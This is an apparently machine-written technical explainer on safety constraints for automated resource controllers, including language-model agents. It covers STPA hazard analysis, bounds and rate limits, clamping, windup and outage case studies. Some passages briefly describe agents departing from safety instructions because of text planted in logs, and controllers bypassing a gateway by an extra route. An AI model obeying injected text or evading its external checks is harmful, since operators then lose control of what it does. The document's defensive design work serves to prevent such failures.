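# Safety constraints on automated resource controllers: bounded actions and protected resources

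## What an automated resource controller does and how it can do harm

An automated resource controller is software that repeatedly reads measurements from a running system and changes the settings that allot it a resource, such as servers, memory, electrical power or chilled water. A setting is one quantity the controller can change, such as the number of servers, and an action is the full set of values it chooses at one step. Cloud companies, database administrators and building managers use these controllers because demand changes from minute to minute, the settings affect one another, and paying someone to adjust them all night is expensive.

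The controller is useful because it acts without human approval, and most of the danger comes from this too. An administrator who gives a database too much memory makes one mistake and usually notices it, but a controller whose logic produces the same mistake repeats it at every step, possibly on a thousand machines, until a limit, an alarm or a person stops it.

### The control loop

Whatever the resource, the controller goes round the same loop: measure, decide, act, wait.

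Kubernetes, the most widely deployed system for running services across many machines, includes a controller that adds and removes copies of a service. Its documentation page, *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling*, describes a loop that checks resource use every 15 seconds by default. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) rebuilds the controller from its specification for a simulation. The rebuilt controller recommends a number of copies in proportion to measured utilisation, ignores deviations of under 10% from the target, adds copies immediately, and holds back removals over a 300-second window. Google Cloud's *Understand autoscaler decisions* describes a similar calculation, which by default sizes a group of servers for the peak load of a recent period and then applies a minimum and a maximum.

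A database tuner works on a slower cycle. *A Case for Agentic Tuning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, has more than 300 adjustable parameters. The tuner applies a set of values, runs the workload, measures throughput or response time, and uses the result to choose the next set. *AgenticDB* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that some parameters take effect only after a restart, so applying new values can itself interrupt the service.

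Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, ran a controller on two chiller plants, which make cold water to carry heat out of large buildings. One plant served a university campus and the other a mixed commercial and residential block. Every five minutes the controller read 50 measurements, including temperatures, flow rates and which machines were on, and chose 12 values, which were a mix of temperature targets and on-off commands. The building's own management system then ran safety checks and could change these values before the equipment received them. The controller, whose design was based on the one Google had used to cool its data centres, used about 9% and 13% less energy at the two sites than hand-written rules did.

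A good deal goes wrong while a controller waits, because its actions take time to show their effect. In the chiller plants, a new flow rate took hold within about five minutes, but a chiller could switch on or off only once in two hours, so a decision to stop one needed a two-hour forecast. New servers also take time to start. Google Cloud lets operators set an initialization period, during which a new machine's readings may not reflect normal use.

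Khilji and colleagues simulated a controller that ignores such delays. It followed a bare threshold rule, using readings that arrived 10 seconds late. It repeatedly swung between the smallest and largest permitted number of copies, while utilisation repeatedly spiked to roughly three times overload. Each change was allowed, but the sequence of changes caused harm. On the same workload, the Kubernetes-style controller, with its tolerance and slow removals, stayed in a narrow band.

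### Fixed rules, learned policies and language-model agents

Most controllers in use follow fixed rules that engineers write and retune by hand. *SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022) examined the 77 management programs on the server nodes of Microsoft's Azure cloud and found that none used learning on the node. Fixed rules need little computing power and are reliable, but they respond only to the current reading, one step at a time. They also make it easier to set limits, because an engineer can read a rule and work out every value it could produce.

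A learned policy replaces the rule with a function fitted to data. *Park*, by Mao, Negi and colleagues (2019), presents 12 computer-systems problems for such methods, from job scheduling to video streaming. Learning beat the existing rules in several and performed unreliably in many others. Khilji and colleagues found in 2026 that learned control of cloud services was still not used in production at scale, and that the published comparisons could not show whether it should be. When readings arrived late, one well-known learned autoscaler beat a simple threshold rule by 965 cost units, but beat the Kubernetes-style controller by only 23. When readings were timely, the Kubernetes-style controller had the lower cost. A designer of limits will probably encounter learned controllers less often than the research literature suggests, though some do run real equipment, such as the chiller plants.

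The newest kind of controller uses a large language model to decide what to do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a language-model agent as a model plus surrounding software that lets it act through tools, observe the outcome and repeat, which is the same control loop. In AgenticDB, the model acts as a database administrator. It uses runtime statistics to diagnose what is slowing the database down, then proposes changes to the database and the operating system beneath it. *SAIR* (2026) uses a language model to scale machine-learning services and includes records of earlier actions and their results in the prompt.

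These agents have faults that a threshold rule cannot have. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) lists an agent that confuses the live system with a test copy because their names look alike, and one that departs from its safety instructions because of text in a log file. It also lists acting on outdated metrics, a fault that older controllers share. According to the review *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), reliability depends critically on the control system around the model, especially once the model can make changes as well as read data. The same holds for any learned controller, because nobody can list a neural network's outputs by reading its weights, so dependable limits have to be enforced outside it.

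### Reward, exploration and the pull towards the edge

Reinforcement learning, a common way to train a learned controller, has a small vocabulary of its own. The state is the description of the system from which the controller chooses an action. The reward is a number that scores each step. A policy is a mapping from states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, give the standard goal, which is to find the policy that maximises

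E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ],

where rₜ is the reward at step t, E is the average over everything that might happen, and γ is a factor, typically a little below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. In the chiller plants the state was the 50 measurements, the action was the 12 values, and the reward was the energy used in five minutes with a minus sign in front.

Training also needs exploration, which means trying actions with uncertain results to learn from them. Wang and colleagues built a controller that raises processor speeds when a workload can benefit. Once a second it picks a speed, following its learned policy 90% of the time and choosing at random the other 10%. SAIR also forces random probes, because a language model may otherwise explore too little. On a live system, each probe tests an uncertain action on a real user's workload. The learning can also go wrong, for example because of faulty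 counters or delays that leave predictions out of date. In one failure that Wang and colleagues induced, the processor controller increased power draw by 268% without safeguards and by 18% with them.

The reward matters even more than the exploration because it sets the direction of the search. Designers usually build it from speed and cost. The autoscaler in *Learning to Remember* (2026) gives a weight of 0.55 to response time and smaller weights to processor efficiency, successful requests and stability. Responses within 20 milliseconds earn the full response-time score, which falls linearly up to 50 milliseconds and becomes a sharp penalty beyond that. Under such a reward, spare capacity lowers the score during ordinary load, and harm to anything the formula leaves out does not affect it. Training therefore keeps cutting spare capacity until a limit stops it.

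Suppose a designer wants to keep some quantity down and sets a limit, d, on its expected total, but every policy with the highest possible reward would break that limit. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that every policy with the highest reward among those allowed then has an expected total of exactly d.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the best allowed policy has an expected cost J below the limit d. A policy with the highest possible reward must have a cost K above d. A mixed policy chooses between the two at the start, running the high-reward policy with probability λ and the allowed one otherwise. Any λ above zero raises the expected reward. The expected cost becomes (1 − λ)J + λK, which stays within d as long as λ is no larger than (d − J)/(K − J). An ordinary policy without this initial random choice can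 achieve the same expected reward and cost. There is therefore an allowed policy with a higher reward, which contradicts the assumption that the original was the best.

The theorem describes the optimal policy for systems with finitely many states and actions. In practice, training may stall before reaching that policy, and a given neural network may be unable to represent it. It is still safer to design for a controller that ends up working at its limit, so the limit should be a level at which the system can run continuously.

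### Constraints on actions and constraints on outcomes

Khilji and colleagues object to putting a service guarantee into the reward at all. The system has to keep a guarantee, but a weighted sum lets the controller break it in exchange for savings elsewhere. The alternative is to make the guarantee a constraint, which the controller must satisfy no matter how much reward it could gain by violating it.

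An action constraint applies only to the values the controller proposes, so software can check it before anything happens. An outcome constraint applies to what the system does afterwards, so checking it in advance requires a prediction. Yang and colleagues describe two database faults that show the difference. PostgreSQL will not start if one parameter sets its change log to the minimal level while another allows processes that send the log to other machines. Software can catch this every time by comparing the two values. An oversized memory buffer may exhaust the machine's memory, but the buffer size alone is not enough to predict this, because it also depends on what else needs memory at that moment. For example, Lin and colleagues note that a large number of connections multiplies the memory that queries take.

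Khilji and colleagues attribute the difference to what an engineer can know beforehand. The interface determines a command's immediate effect, but the later consequences depend on queues, contention and the behaviour of other customers, which no simulator fully reproduces. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes a related distinction between explicit constraints, which a formula can check, and implicit ones, for which the checking function must be learned from data.

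Luo and colleagues had to handle 59 constraints on actions and 24 on later measurements. At each step their software generated up to 100,000 candidate actions that met all 59. A group of neural networks then predicted, for each candidate, the energy use and the most extreme value that each constrained measurement would reach. For a measurement with an upper limit u, the software kept a candidate only if

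μ + ασ ≤ u,

where μ is the average prediction, σ is the spread among the networks and α sets how much that spread counts. The action constraints therefore held by construction. The outcome constraints held only as far as the predictions were right. The plants did sometimes stray outside them, at a rate comparable to that under the hand-written rules.

### Limits that must always hold and limits on an average

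Research on safe reinforcement learning often states its limits as averages. In the standard form that Kushwaha and colleagues give, the expected total E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] must not exceed d, where cₜ is the cost at step t. A controller can meet that condition and still have some very bad hours if enough good ones offset them. Fan and colleagues prove that if the best policy's average is exactly at the limit and the cost varies from run to run, some runs will exceed the limit.

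An instantaneous constraint is stricter and requires cₜ ≤ d at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm, where a single excess of torque can ruin the motors. There are also intermediate forms. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes one that requires the total cost of a run to stay within budget with probability 1 but allows a high cost at a single step.

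The right form of constraint depends on whether a good hour can make up for a bad one, as it can for an electricity bill but not for a server that has run out of memory. Luo and colleagues used both kinds of strictness in one controller, which could never break an action constraint but could let measurements stray slightly outside their limits.

### The running example

For example, a controller might set two numbers once a minute: the number of servers in a web service, n, and the number of connections each server keeps open to one shared database, c. Each server sends its queries through these connections. A larger c gives faster responses because fewer requests have to wait for a free connection.

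| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Servers, n | 4 to 40 |
| Database connections per server, c | 5 to 25 |
| Connections the database accepts in total | 400 |
| Requests one server can handle | 100 a second |
| Highest load | 4,000 requests a second |
| Fastest rise in load | 200 requests a second in any one minute |
| Time for a new server to start | 3 minutes |
| Time to remove a server | none |
| Interval between actions | 1 minute |

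The action is the pair (n, c). The state includes the current load, the response time, and the numbers of running and starting servers. The reward increases with faster responses and decreases with more servers, which favours a higher c and the smallest n that can carry the load. The ranges for n and c are action constraints. Response time is an outcome, and the owner of the service might accept a target for its average. The database's limit of 400 connections has to hold at every moment, because the database refuses any connection beyond it, and lower load later doesn't undo the failed requests.

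## Turning possible harms into constraints

The database's manual would give the limit of 400 connections, but no manual lists the other ways a controller could harm the web service. A designer has to work those out before the controller runs. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a procedure for doing this. Engineers use it in aviation and other high-risk industries. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains it step by step.

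Older hazard analysis methods mostly look for parts that might break. STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as specified. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing sensors produced a false signal when its legs unfolded. The software treated the signal as touchdown and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Such noise was normal for the sensors, but the software's requirements did not mention it.

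### Losses and hazards

The analyst first lists the losses, which are outcomes the system's stakeholders consider unacceptable. For the web service, these might be failed requests, money spent on idle servers, and lost data.

The next list is of hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside it are bad enough. It has to describe the whole system, so "a server crashes" does not qualify, because that is only a possible cause. It also has to be something the designers can control and want to prevent, which rules out "load is high". The web service has four:

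- The ready servers cannot carry the load.
- The servers try to hold more than 400 database connections.
- Many more servers are running than the load needs.
- The database or its backups are missing.

The analyst negates each hazard to get a constraint on the whole system, such as "the ready servers must be able to carry the load". To derive limits on the controller, the analyst then draws the control loop and examines the controller's actions one by one.

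### Four ways to go wrong when removing servers

Leveson and Thomas list four ways in which a control action can lead to a hazard: the controller doesn't give it when it is needed; gives it when it does harm; gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or stops it too soon or continues it too long. For each, the analyst has to state the context that makes the action harmful, because an action that is always harmful would have no place in the design. The analyst should include cases that an existing safeguard covers, since the safeguard may fail.

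For "remove servers", the results might look like this:

| Type | Harmful case | Testable constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | Load falls in the evening, but the extra servers run all night | If the ready servers have exceeded the spare-capacity minimum (next row) by more than 5 for 30 minutes, the controller must remove at least one |
| Given when harmful | A removal leaves too few servers for a sudden rise in load | After a removal, the number of ready servers must be at least load ÷ 100 + 8, rounded up, with a maximum requirement of 40 |
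| Too early, too late or out of order | Servers open extra connections before the removals that make room for them | Total connections must not exceed 400 at any moment, including during a change |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Removals continue minute after minute because the load reading is stuck | No more than 2 servers may leave in any minute |

The spare-capacity rule keeps 8 extra servers to cover load growth during delays. After removing a server, the controller cannot act again for one minute, and any server it then orders takes three minutes to start. The load can rise by 4 × 200 = 800 requests a second in those four minutes, which takes 8 servers to handle. At a load of 2,000 requests a second, 20 servers are enough for the current load, but the controller must keep 28. Servers that are still starting do not count toward this total.

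Moving between two allowed settings can still break a limit if the steps run in the wrong order. Suppose a database accepts at most 400 connections, and the controller moves from 20 servers with 20 connections each to 18 servers with 22 each. The totals are 400 and 396, so both settings are within the limit. But if the servers open their new connections before two of them leave, they try to hold 20 × 22 = 440, and the database refuses 40. The software that carries out the action must finish the removals first.

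Strictly, "applied too long" fits only an action that has a duration. Removing one server is instantaneous, but a long run of removals has a duration. If the load reading sticks at zero, the spare-capacity rule lets the controller cut from 40 servers to 8 in one step. With the limit of two removals a minute, this takes 16 minutes. At a true load of 3,200, requests start to fail at the fifth step instead of the first, which leaves a little time for an alarm to go off or a person to step in.

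### When the reading is wrong

The last step of STPA is to work out why a harmful action might occur. *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, a USENIX article by Google's reliability engineers, describes a case very close to the stuck reading. One of Google's controllers reduces a service's quota of computing resources if the service consistently uses less than that quota. The harmful action is to cut the quota below what the service needs, and the constraint is that the controller must not do so.

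In 2021 the controller received far too low a figure for one critical service and calculated a lower quota to match. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could step in, but it did not notify anyone. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage. Holthaus's *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* describes what appears to be the same outage and adds that there were indicators of the coming change, but no engineer was watching them.

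A check that used the same wrong figure would have allowed the cut. A constraint on removals therefore needs a second source for its readings where one exists. For the web service, this could be the request count from the load balancer, which distributes requests among the servers. A waiting period also needs a named person to receive the warning.

### Choosing the kind of constraint

The designer should make it impossible for the controller to take actions it never needs to take. For example, a command that can remove any machine by name can also remove the one that holds the database's backups, which no level of load would justify.

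The controller should also not have the power to cause a harm that its measurements miss, unless someone can add a measurement that reveals the harm in time. Deleting a backup, for example, changes neither the load nor the response time, so no reward or check based on those readings will react. Some database settings trade durability for speed, so the readings improve until a crash destroys data.

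A fixed bound suits a value that is harmful in every state, whatever the other settings are. Seven servers are too few even when there is no load, because the load could reach 800 within four minutes. The web service's lower bound should therefore be 8, not the 4 in its original specification. If a value is harmful only with certain values of another setting, the designer needs a joint constraint. For example, 25 connections per server are fine with 16 servers but not with 17.

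A rate limit is appropriate when the harm comes from the speed of a change, or when people need time to notice a mistake. The remaining harms depend on what the system will do next, so they need a limit on a predicted outcome. The spare-capacity rule is a simple limit of this type, based on the prediction that load will rise as fast as it ever does. A limit on response time needs a more elaborate model. A wrong reading or a poor model can make any such prediction inaccurate, so it makes sense to use the simpler kinds of limit wherever they fit. One hazard may need several kinds of limit, as the shortage of ready servers does here.

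Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, similarly sort the changes a system makes to itself into four groups. Some do not affect safety, some are safe in all conditions, and some are safe only in conditions that the system must confirm first. Designers cannot establish in advance whether the rest are safe, so the system has to assess each one at run time. A designer can check fixed bounds once, but where safety depends on conditions, the designer has to plan for live measurements and for their failure.

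### Putting the check on the command path

A constraint works only if the controller cannot bypass it. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* that software independent of a language-model agent should intercept every command before it runs. They applied STPA to an agent that resolves calendar clashes and emails the people affected. Such an agent might tell a colleague about the user's medical appointment when it moves a meeting. They turned the vague requirement to protect privacy into a rule that software can check: data that should be kept from the recipient must not reach the email tool unless the user confirms it.

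Doshi and colleagues sort rules into those that block a command, require one, allow one without confirmation, or require the user's confirmation. They tested the rules in Alloy, a tool that searches a formal model for sequences of events that break a rule. Alloy quickly found leaks in the model without the rules, but once they were added it found none in the limited-length sequences it searched, and the agent could still do its job. The evidence comes from a model because they had not yet built the interceptor for a real agent.

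In the web service, the controller would send its chosen pair (n, c) to a small gateway program, and only the gateway would hold the credentials for starting servers, removing them and changing their connections. The controller must not have permission to edit the gateway's code or its file of limits. If the controller has an administrator's login or a second route to the cloud provider, it can bypass the gateway, so the designer has to find and close every route of this kind. Other software should go through the gateway too. Otherwise a maintenance script could raise c just as the controller raises n, and neither program would detect that the product had passed 400.

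Somebody also has to keep the limits up to date. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, studied a generic AI company whose coding agent works on the company's own software. The public documents they drew on describe access controls and lists of permitted commands, but not who writes the rules behind them. They warn that individually reasonable exceptions could build up over months until the controls no longer catch much.

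### Limits that exist only as a penalty or a prompt

If breaking a limit only incurs a penalty in the reward, a controller can still break it whenever doing so raises the total reward, and the right penalty is hard to set. Suppose running a server subtracts k points a minute and each failed request subtracts p points. A fully used server handles 6,000 requests a minute, so keeping it raises the reward if 6,000p is greater than k. A spare server needed in only one minute out of a thousand prevents an average of six failures a minute, so keeping it raises the reward only if 6p is greater than k. The penalty has to be a thousand times larger to protect the spare server, and the designer has to guess in advance how rarely it will be needed. A controller that learns only from the penalty must also break the limit before it can learn the penalty for doing so.

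In *RL-STPA*, Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated delivery drone with a reward that included basic safety terms. The drone was supposed to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. In 20 test flights past a single tree with no wind, it always reached the other side but came closer than that. In a wind of 9 metres a second, it succeeded in only 55% of flights. The researchers responded by adding wind to the training and a penalty for flying too close, but did not report whether these changes worked.

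Instructions in a prompt aren't guaranteed to work either. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, gave a language model 20 requests designed to provoke particular failures, such as inventing a safety standard or following instructions hidden in a system description. Adding 21 specific rules to the prompt raised the share of fully safe responses from 10% to 80%. General advice to be helpful, harmless and honest made no measurable difference. The model was writing safety analyses, not controlling servers, but a controller that stayed within its limits only four times out of five would exceed them many times a day.

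Penalties and prompts are still useful alongside an external check, because a controller that tends to stay within its limits proposes fewer actions that the gateway must refuse.

### STPA on AI systems, and its dependence on the analyst

Carlucci and colleagues used STPA to examine the command that stops a running agent. They found that a correct command could still fail if slow monitoring or approval delayed it until after the damage. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, compiled prompts to help analysts think of causes specific to AI. They covered only a simple control loop, not systems with several agents or systems that modify themselves.

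Google has the most practical experience applying STPA to software. According to the USENIX article, its engineers found hundreds of possible accident scenarios, and each analysis took some engineer-weeks. But Holthaus reports that most people who attended Google's STPA workshop did not later try the method on their own systems.

Comparisons of STPA with older methods have had mixed results. Leveson and Thomas say that in every evaluation, STPA found all the scenarios that the traditional methods found, plus others, and took much less time and money. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students tried three methods, and STPA was the most thorough but the slowest. Sulaman and co-authors applied STPA and failure mode and effects analysis, which examines how each part could fail, to a vehicle collision-avoidance system and got similar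 results from both.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe action "provably complete", but an analyst can still miss cases within each type. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would probably identify different hazards from the same documents. Results also varied between language models when Tetteh and colleagues had five of them analyse the same three systems, with the average number of unsafe actions per system ranging from 45 to 183. Their software creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, action and type so that the model cannot skip one. It also rejects constraints that contain untestable words such as "adequate" or "timely".

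The analyst must still supply the context for each blank entry. An analyst who thinks only about load when considering "remove servers" will miss the case in which 20 servers open 440 connections. Checking whether the value of any other setting or measurement could make the removal harmful would probably uncover it. Such checks do not help with a loss missing from the initial list of losses, because the analyst derives every hazard and constraint from that list.

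## Setting limits on each value and on how fast it may change

The easiest constraints to enforce are a minimum and maximum value for a single setting and limits on how fast it may rise and fall. A gateway can check them with a few comparisons, and an engineer can verify the code by reading it. Choosing the numbers is harder, because the limits must be tight enough to prevent harmful changes but not so tight that they could cause an outage themselves.

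### Choosing the bounds

The documentation for Gardener, a tool for managing Kubernetes clusters, advises operators to set the minimum based on their availability requirements and the maximum based on the theoretical maximum load.

The lower bound on a capacity setting should be the smallest capacity that still leaves enough after a failure. The web service's lower bound of 8 servers covers a sudden rise in load, but not the loss of a data centre. If the owner spreads the servers evenly over three data centres and wants the service to survive the loss of one, the bound rises to 12, since losing 4 leaves 8.

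The upper bound depends on the load, the suppliers and the budget. If each server handles 100 requests a second, the peak load of 4,000 needs 40 servers. A cloud account with a quota of 30 machines could not supply them, even if the bound allowed it. The database also limits supply, because it can give each of 40 servers only 10 connections. When setting the budget, the owner should assume that a fault will one day keep the controller at its maximum for a whole weekend. Running 40 servers for 60 hours uses 2,400 server-hours. If the owner cannot pay for that, the bound has to be lower, and somebody must decide which requests the service will turn away at peak load.

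### Choosing a rate limit for each direction

Increases and decreases should rarely have the same rate limit. Kubernetes' *KEP-853* (2019), the design document for its configurable rate limits, recommends that business-critical web services grow as fast as possible and shrink very slowly. Adding servers unnecessarily wastes some money, but removing them may leave too few for the next rise in traffic. In an example from Gardener, a service may double in size every minute but lose only one copy every five minutes.

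The number of connections per server, c, needs more caution when it increases, because raising c uses up the database's connections and lowering it frees them. The limit must also account for the number of servers, since with 20 servers, raising c by 1 a minute adds 20 connections a minute to the database.

The web service already has a limit of 2 removals a minute. At that rate, going from 40 servers to 16 after a peak takes 12 minutes and uses only about two server-hours more than removing all 24 at once. Additions need a looser limit because the load can rise by two servers' worth every minute. With a limit of one addition a minute, requests would begin to fail in the sixth minute if the load rose at full speed from zero. A limit of 4 leaves two additions a minute to make up for earlier mistakes and still prevents one false reading from starting 32 servers at once.

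### The order in which real autoscalers apply their limits

Google Cloud's autoscaler sizes a group for the recent peak load and applies the minimum and maximum. Its scale-in controls then limit how far the group may shrink below its largest size in a recent window.

Suppose the recent peak load needs 30 machines. The group must have between 10 and 100 machines and may shrink by at most 20 from its largest size in the past 30 minutes. The recommendation of 30 is within the bounds, but if the largest size was 70, the scale-in controls raise it to 50. A group that now has 65 machines can then lose 15. All 15 may go at once, so Google Cloud advises choosing a reduction that the application can survive in a single step.

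Kubernetes calculates the size with the formula

desired copies = ⌈current copies × measured value ÷ target value⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. Twenty copies at 90% utilisation, with a target of 60%, become 30. In the 2019 design, the controller next applies the rate limits and then a stabilization window. Before shrinking a service, it looks back over the window and uses the highest recommendation it finds. The design document gives an example with 10 copies and a ten-minute window. One recommendation of 10 keeps the service at 10, although all the later ones are 8 or 9. When that recommendation drops out of the window, the service shrinks to 9, even though the newest recommendation is 7.

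The default settings protect the service less than they appear to. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the default rate limit lets the controller remove 100% of the copies every 15 seconds, so only the five-minute window delays removals. A false reading that lasts six minutes can therefore cut the service straight to its minimum number of copies.

Adding a stricter rate limit may also have no effect, because Kubernetes by default follows whichever limit allows the largest change. If a service has 80 copies and limits of 4 copies a minute and 10% a minute, Kubernetes can remove 8 copies in the first step and 8 more in the next, because 10% of the remaining 72 is 7.2, which it rounds up. The stricter limit applies only if the operator sets the selection policy to "Min".

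A rate limit also needs a record of recent changes. The Kubernetes design keeps this record in the controller's memory, so a restart erases it and the controller may then change the size immediately. Google Cloud's autoscaler keeps calculating while it is switched off and applies the result as soon as someone turns it back on. Its documentation shows a group dropping from 80 machines to 40 this way and calls the drop safe because the background calculation followed the scale-in controls, but the application still loses half its machines in one step. The web service's gateway should store the times of recent removals on disk and use them to apply the rate limit.

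### Working through one clamped step

Clamping means replacing a value outside the limits with the nearest value inside them. Let x be the setting's current value, u the proposed value, L and U the bounds, and r₋ and r₊ the largest decrease and increase allowed in one step. The gateway calculates

low = max(L, x − r₋)

high = min(U, x + r₊)

applied value = min(max(u, low), high).

Suppose 30 servers are running and the controller proposes 21. The total must stay between 8 and 40, and each change may remove at most 2 servers or add at most 4. So low is max(8, 30 − 2) = 28, and high is min(40, 30 + 4) = 34. Because 21 is below low, the gateway applies 28 instead. At a load of 2,000 requests a second, the separate spare-capacity rule also allows 28, so the gateway removes two servers.

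The limits can conflict when the current value is already outside the bounds. If an operator lowers the maximum to 30 while 40 servers are running, low is 38 and high is 30. The formula above gives 30, so the controller removes ten servers in one step. *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (Fujita and Maeda, 2018) uses the two functions in the opposite order, as max(min(u, high), low). That version gives 38, and the service takes five minutes to reach 30. It is better for removing servers, because a sudden loss of capacity is harmful. For connections per server, the new maximum should take effect immediately, because the database refuses any connection over its limit.

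### Windup

A controller with memory can go wrong if it receives no signal that the gateway has clamped its proposal. Many classical controllers keep a running total of the error, called the integral, so that a small but lasting error eventually produces a correction. While a limit blocks the correction, the error remains and the total keeps growing, a problem called integral windup. When conditions change, the controller must reduce the accumulated total before it can respond.

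Suppose the web service has the lower bound of 12 servers for three data centres, and its controller sets a target of load ÷ 100 + 8 servers. Every minute, the controller subtracts the number of servers running or on order from the target and adds the difference to a total, which is its next proposal. On a night with no load, the target is 8 but the service has 12 servers, so the total falls by 4 a minute. After half an hour, it has gone from 12 to −108.

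The load then rises by 200 requests a second every minute. The total does not exceed 12 again until the thirteenth minute, when the load is 2,600 and the 12 servers can handle only 1,200. If the total had stayed at 12 overnight, the controller would have ordered more servers in the third minute, and they would have been ready just in time, in the sixth.

*Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation* (Sarhadi, 2026) reviews the usual remedies for windup. The controller can stop adding to the total while a limit is active, or reduce the total in proportion to the gap between the proposed and applied values. In the web service, the gateway could report the value it applied, and the controller could restart its total from there. The Kubernetes formula avoids this kind of windup because it starts each calculation from the current number of copies.

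Rate limits can cause windup too. Sarhadi notes that windup can also occur in controllers without an integral term if the system they control is slow or unstable. He simulated the steering of an underwater vehicle whose rudder could turn at most 20 degrees to either side and move at most 30 degrees a second. Controllers designed without regard to these limits became unstable. Two simple controllers, each with one extra correction term, followed the course about as well as a more complex controller that planned ahead within the limits.

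A rate limit delays corrections as well as mistakes, so it does not always make a system safer. Sarhadi links limits on how fast control surfaces can move to accidents involving the Gripen and YF-22 fighter aircraft. Engineers should retest a controller with its rate limits switched on, even if it was stable without them.

### Learning from a clamped action

Limits cause a problem for a learned controller because different proposals can lead to the same result. If the maximum is 40 servers, then proposals of 41, 60 and 90 all produce 40 servers and earn the same reward. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. A learner that attributes the result to its proposal will estimate the same value for every proposal above 40. If it proposes 60 when 25 would be best, trying 58 or 62 doesn't change the reward, so it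 gets no sign that a lower proposal would be better.

*Clipped Action Policy Gradient* reports that learners usually train as if their actions had not been clamped. For the training methods it covers, the updates are still correct on average but contain more random variation than necessary. Fujita and Maeda reduced this variation by treating all proposals beyond a bound as a single outcome. Learning can still be slow because a policy that has drifted far beyond a bound rarely tries a value inside it, as *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out.

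Markgraf and colleagues describe a common remedy, which is to subtract a penalty of

w(u − applied value)²

from the reward, where w is a weight that the designer chooses. With a maximum of 40, a proposal of 45 costs 25w and one of 90 costs 2,500w, so the learner has a reason to move back towards the allowed range. A fixed penalty for every clamped proposal would not show which direction to move in. In earlier experiments that Markgraf and colleagues cite, controllers with a proportional penalty often did better than those with a fixed penalty or none.

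The gateway should log both the proposed and the applied values. If it logs only the applied values, an operator who raises the maximum from 40 to 60 may not realise that the controller has been proposing 60 for months. The controller's next action could then start 20 servers, even though it has no data on the effects of running 60.

### The price of separate bounds

The database's limit of 400 connections applies to the product n × c, but each bound limits either n or c alone. To keep the product within 400 using only bounds, the designer must choose them so that the largest allowed n times the largest allowed c is at most 400.

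| Largest n | Largest c | Highest load the servers can carry | Connections in use with 16 servers at the largest c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 4,000 requests a second | 160 |
| 25 | 16 | 2,500 requests a second | 256 |
| 16 | 25 | 1,600 requests a second | 400 |

If the service has to handle its full load, c can never exceed 10. But with 16 servers running, this leaves 240 of the database's connections unused while requests wait for a free one. Allowing c to reach 25 avoids this waste but limits the service to 16 servers, which can serve at most 1,600 requests a second.

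With n between 8 and 40 and c between 5 and 25, 443 pairs of whole numbers have a product of at most 400. Capping c at 10 keeps 198 of these safe settings, and capping n at 16 keeps 189. The bounds in the middle row of the table keep 216, the most possible with separate bounds that exclude every product above 400. Separate bounds therefore always rule out more than half of the safe settings.

With separate limits of 40 on n and 10 on c, the total n × c cannot exceed 400, whatever order the changes happen in and even if two programs change the settings without communicating. A joint constraint, however, needs an accurate reading of both settings and control over the order of changes. If the gateway cannot provide these, the designer should limit c to 10 and accept slower responses at low load to avoid failed requests at high load.

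### The outages at Amazon S3 and Reddit

On 28 February 2017, S3, Amazon's file storage service, failed in one of its main regions. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, an employee was following an established procedure to remove a few servers from a subsystem used for billing. The employee mistyped one input, and the tool removed more servers than intended. The removed servers supported two other subsystems, one that recorded where every file was and one that assigned space to new files. Both lost so much capacity that they needed a full restart.

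The command ran at 9:37 in the morning, and S3 was not operating normally until 1:54 in the afternoon. AWS had not fully restarted these subsystems in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown so much that the restart took longer than expected. AWS did not publish how many servers were removed or how quickly, but concluded that the tool had "allowed too much capacity to be removed too quickly". It added a rate limit to slow the tool down and a lower bound that stops any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. The bound applies to each subsystem because a minimum for S3 as a whole could still let a tool empty one small but essential part.

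In August 2016, Reddit's autoscaler removed servers during a migration. Williams, who led infrastructure development at the company, describes the incident in *The Evolution of Reddit.com's Architecture*. Reddit was moving to a new cluster of ZooKeeper, the software the autoscaler used to check which servers were alive. Engineers switched the autoscaler off and began pointing the servers to the new cluster. When they were about a third of the way through, a configuration tool that ran every half hour switched the autoscaler back on. The autoscaler was still reading the old cluster, where the servers that had moved no longer appeared, so it treated them as unhealthy and terminated them.

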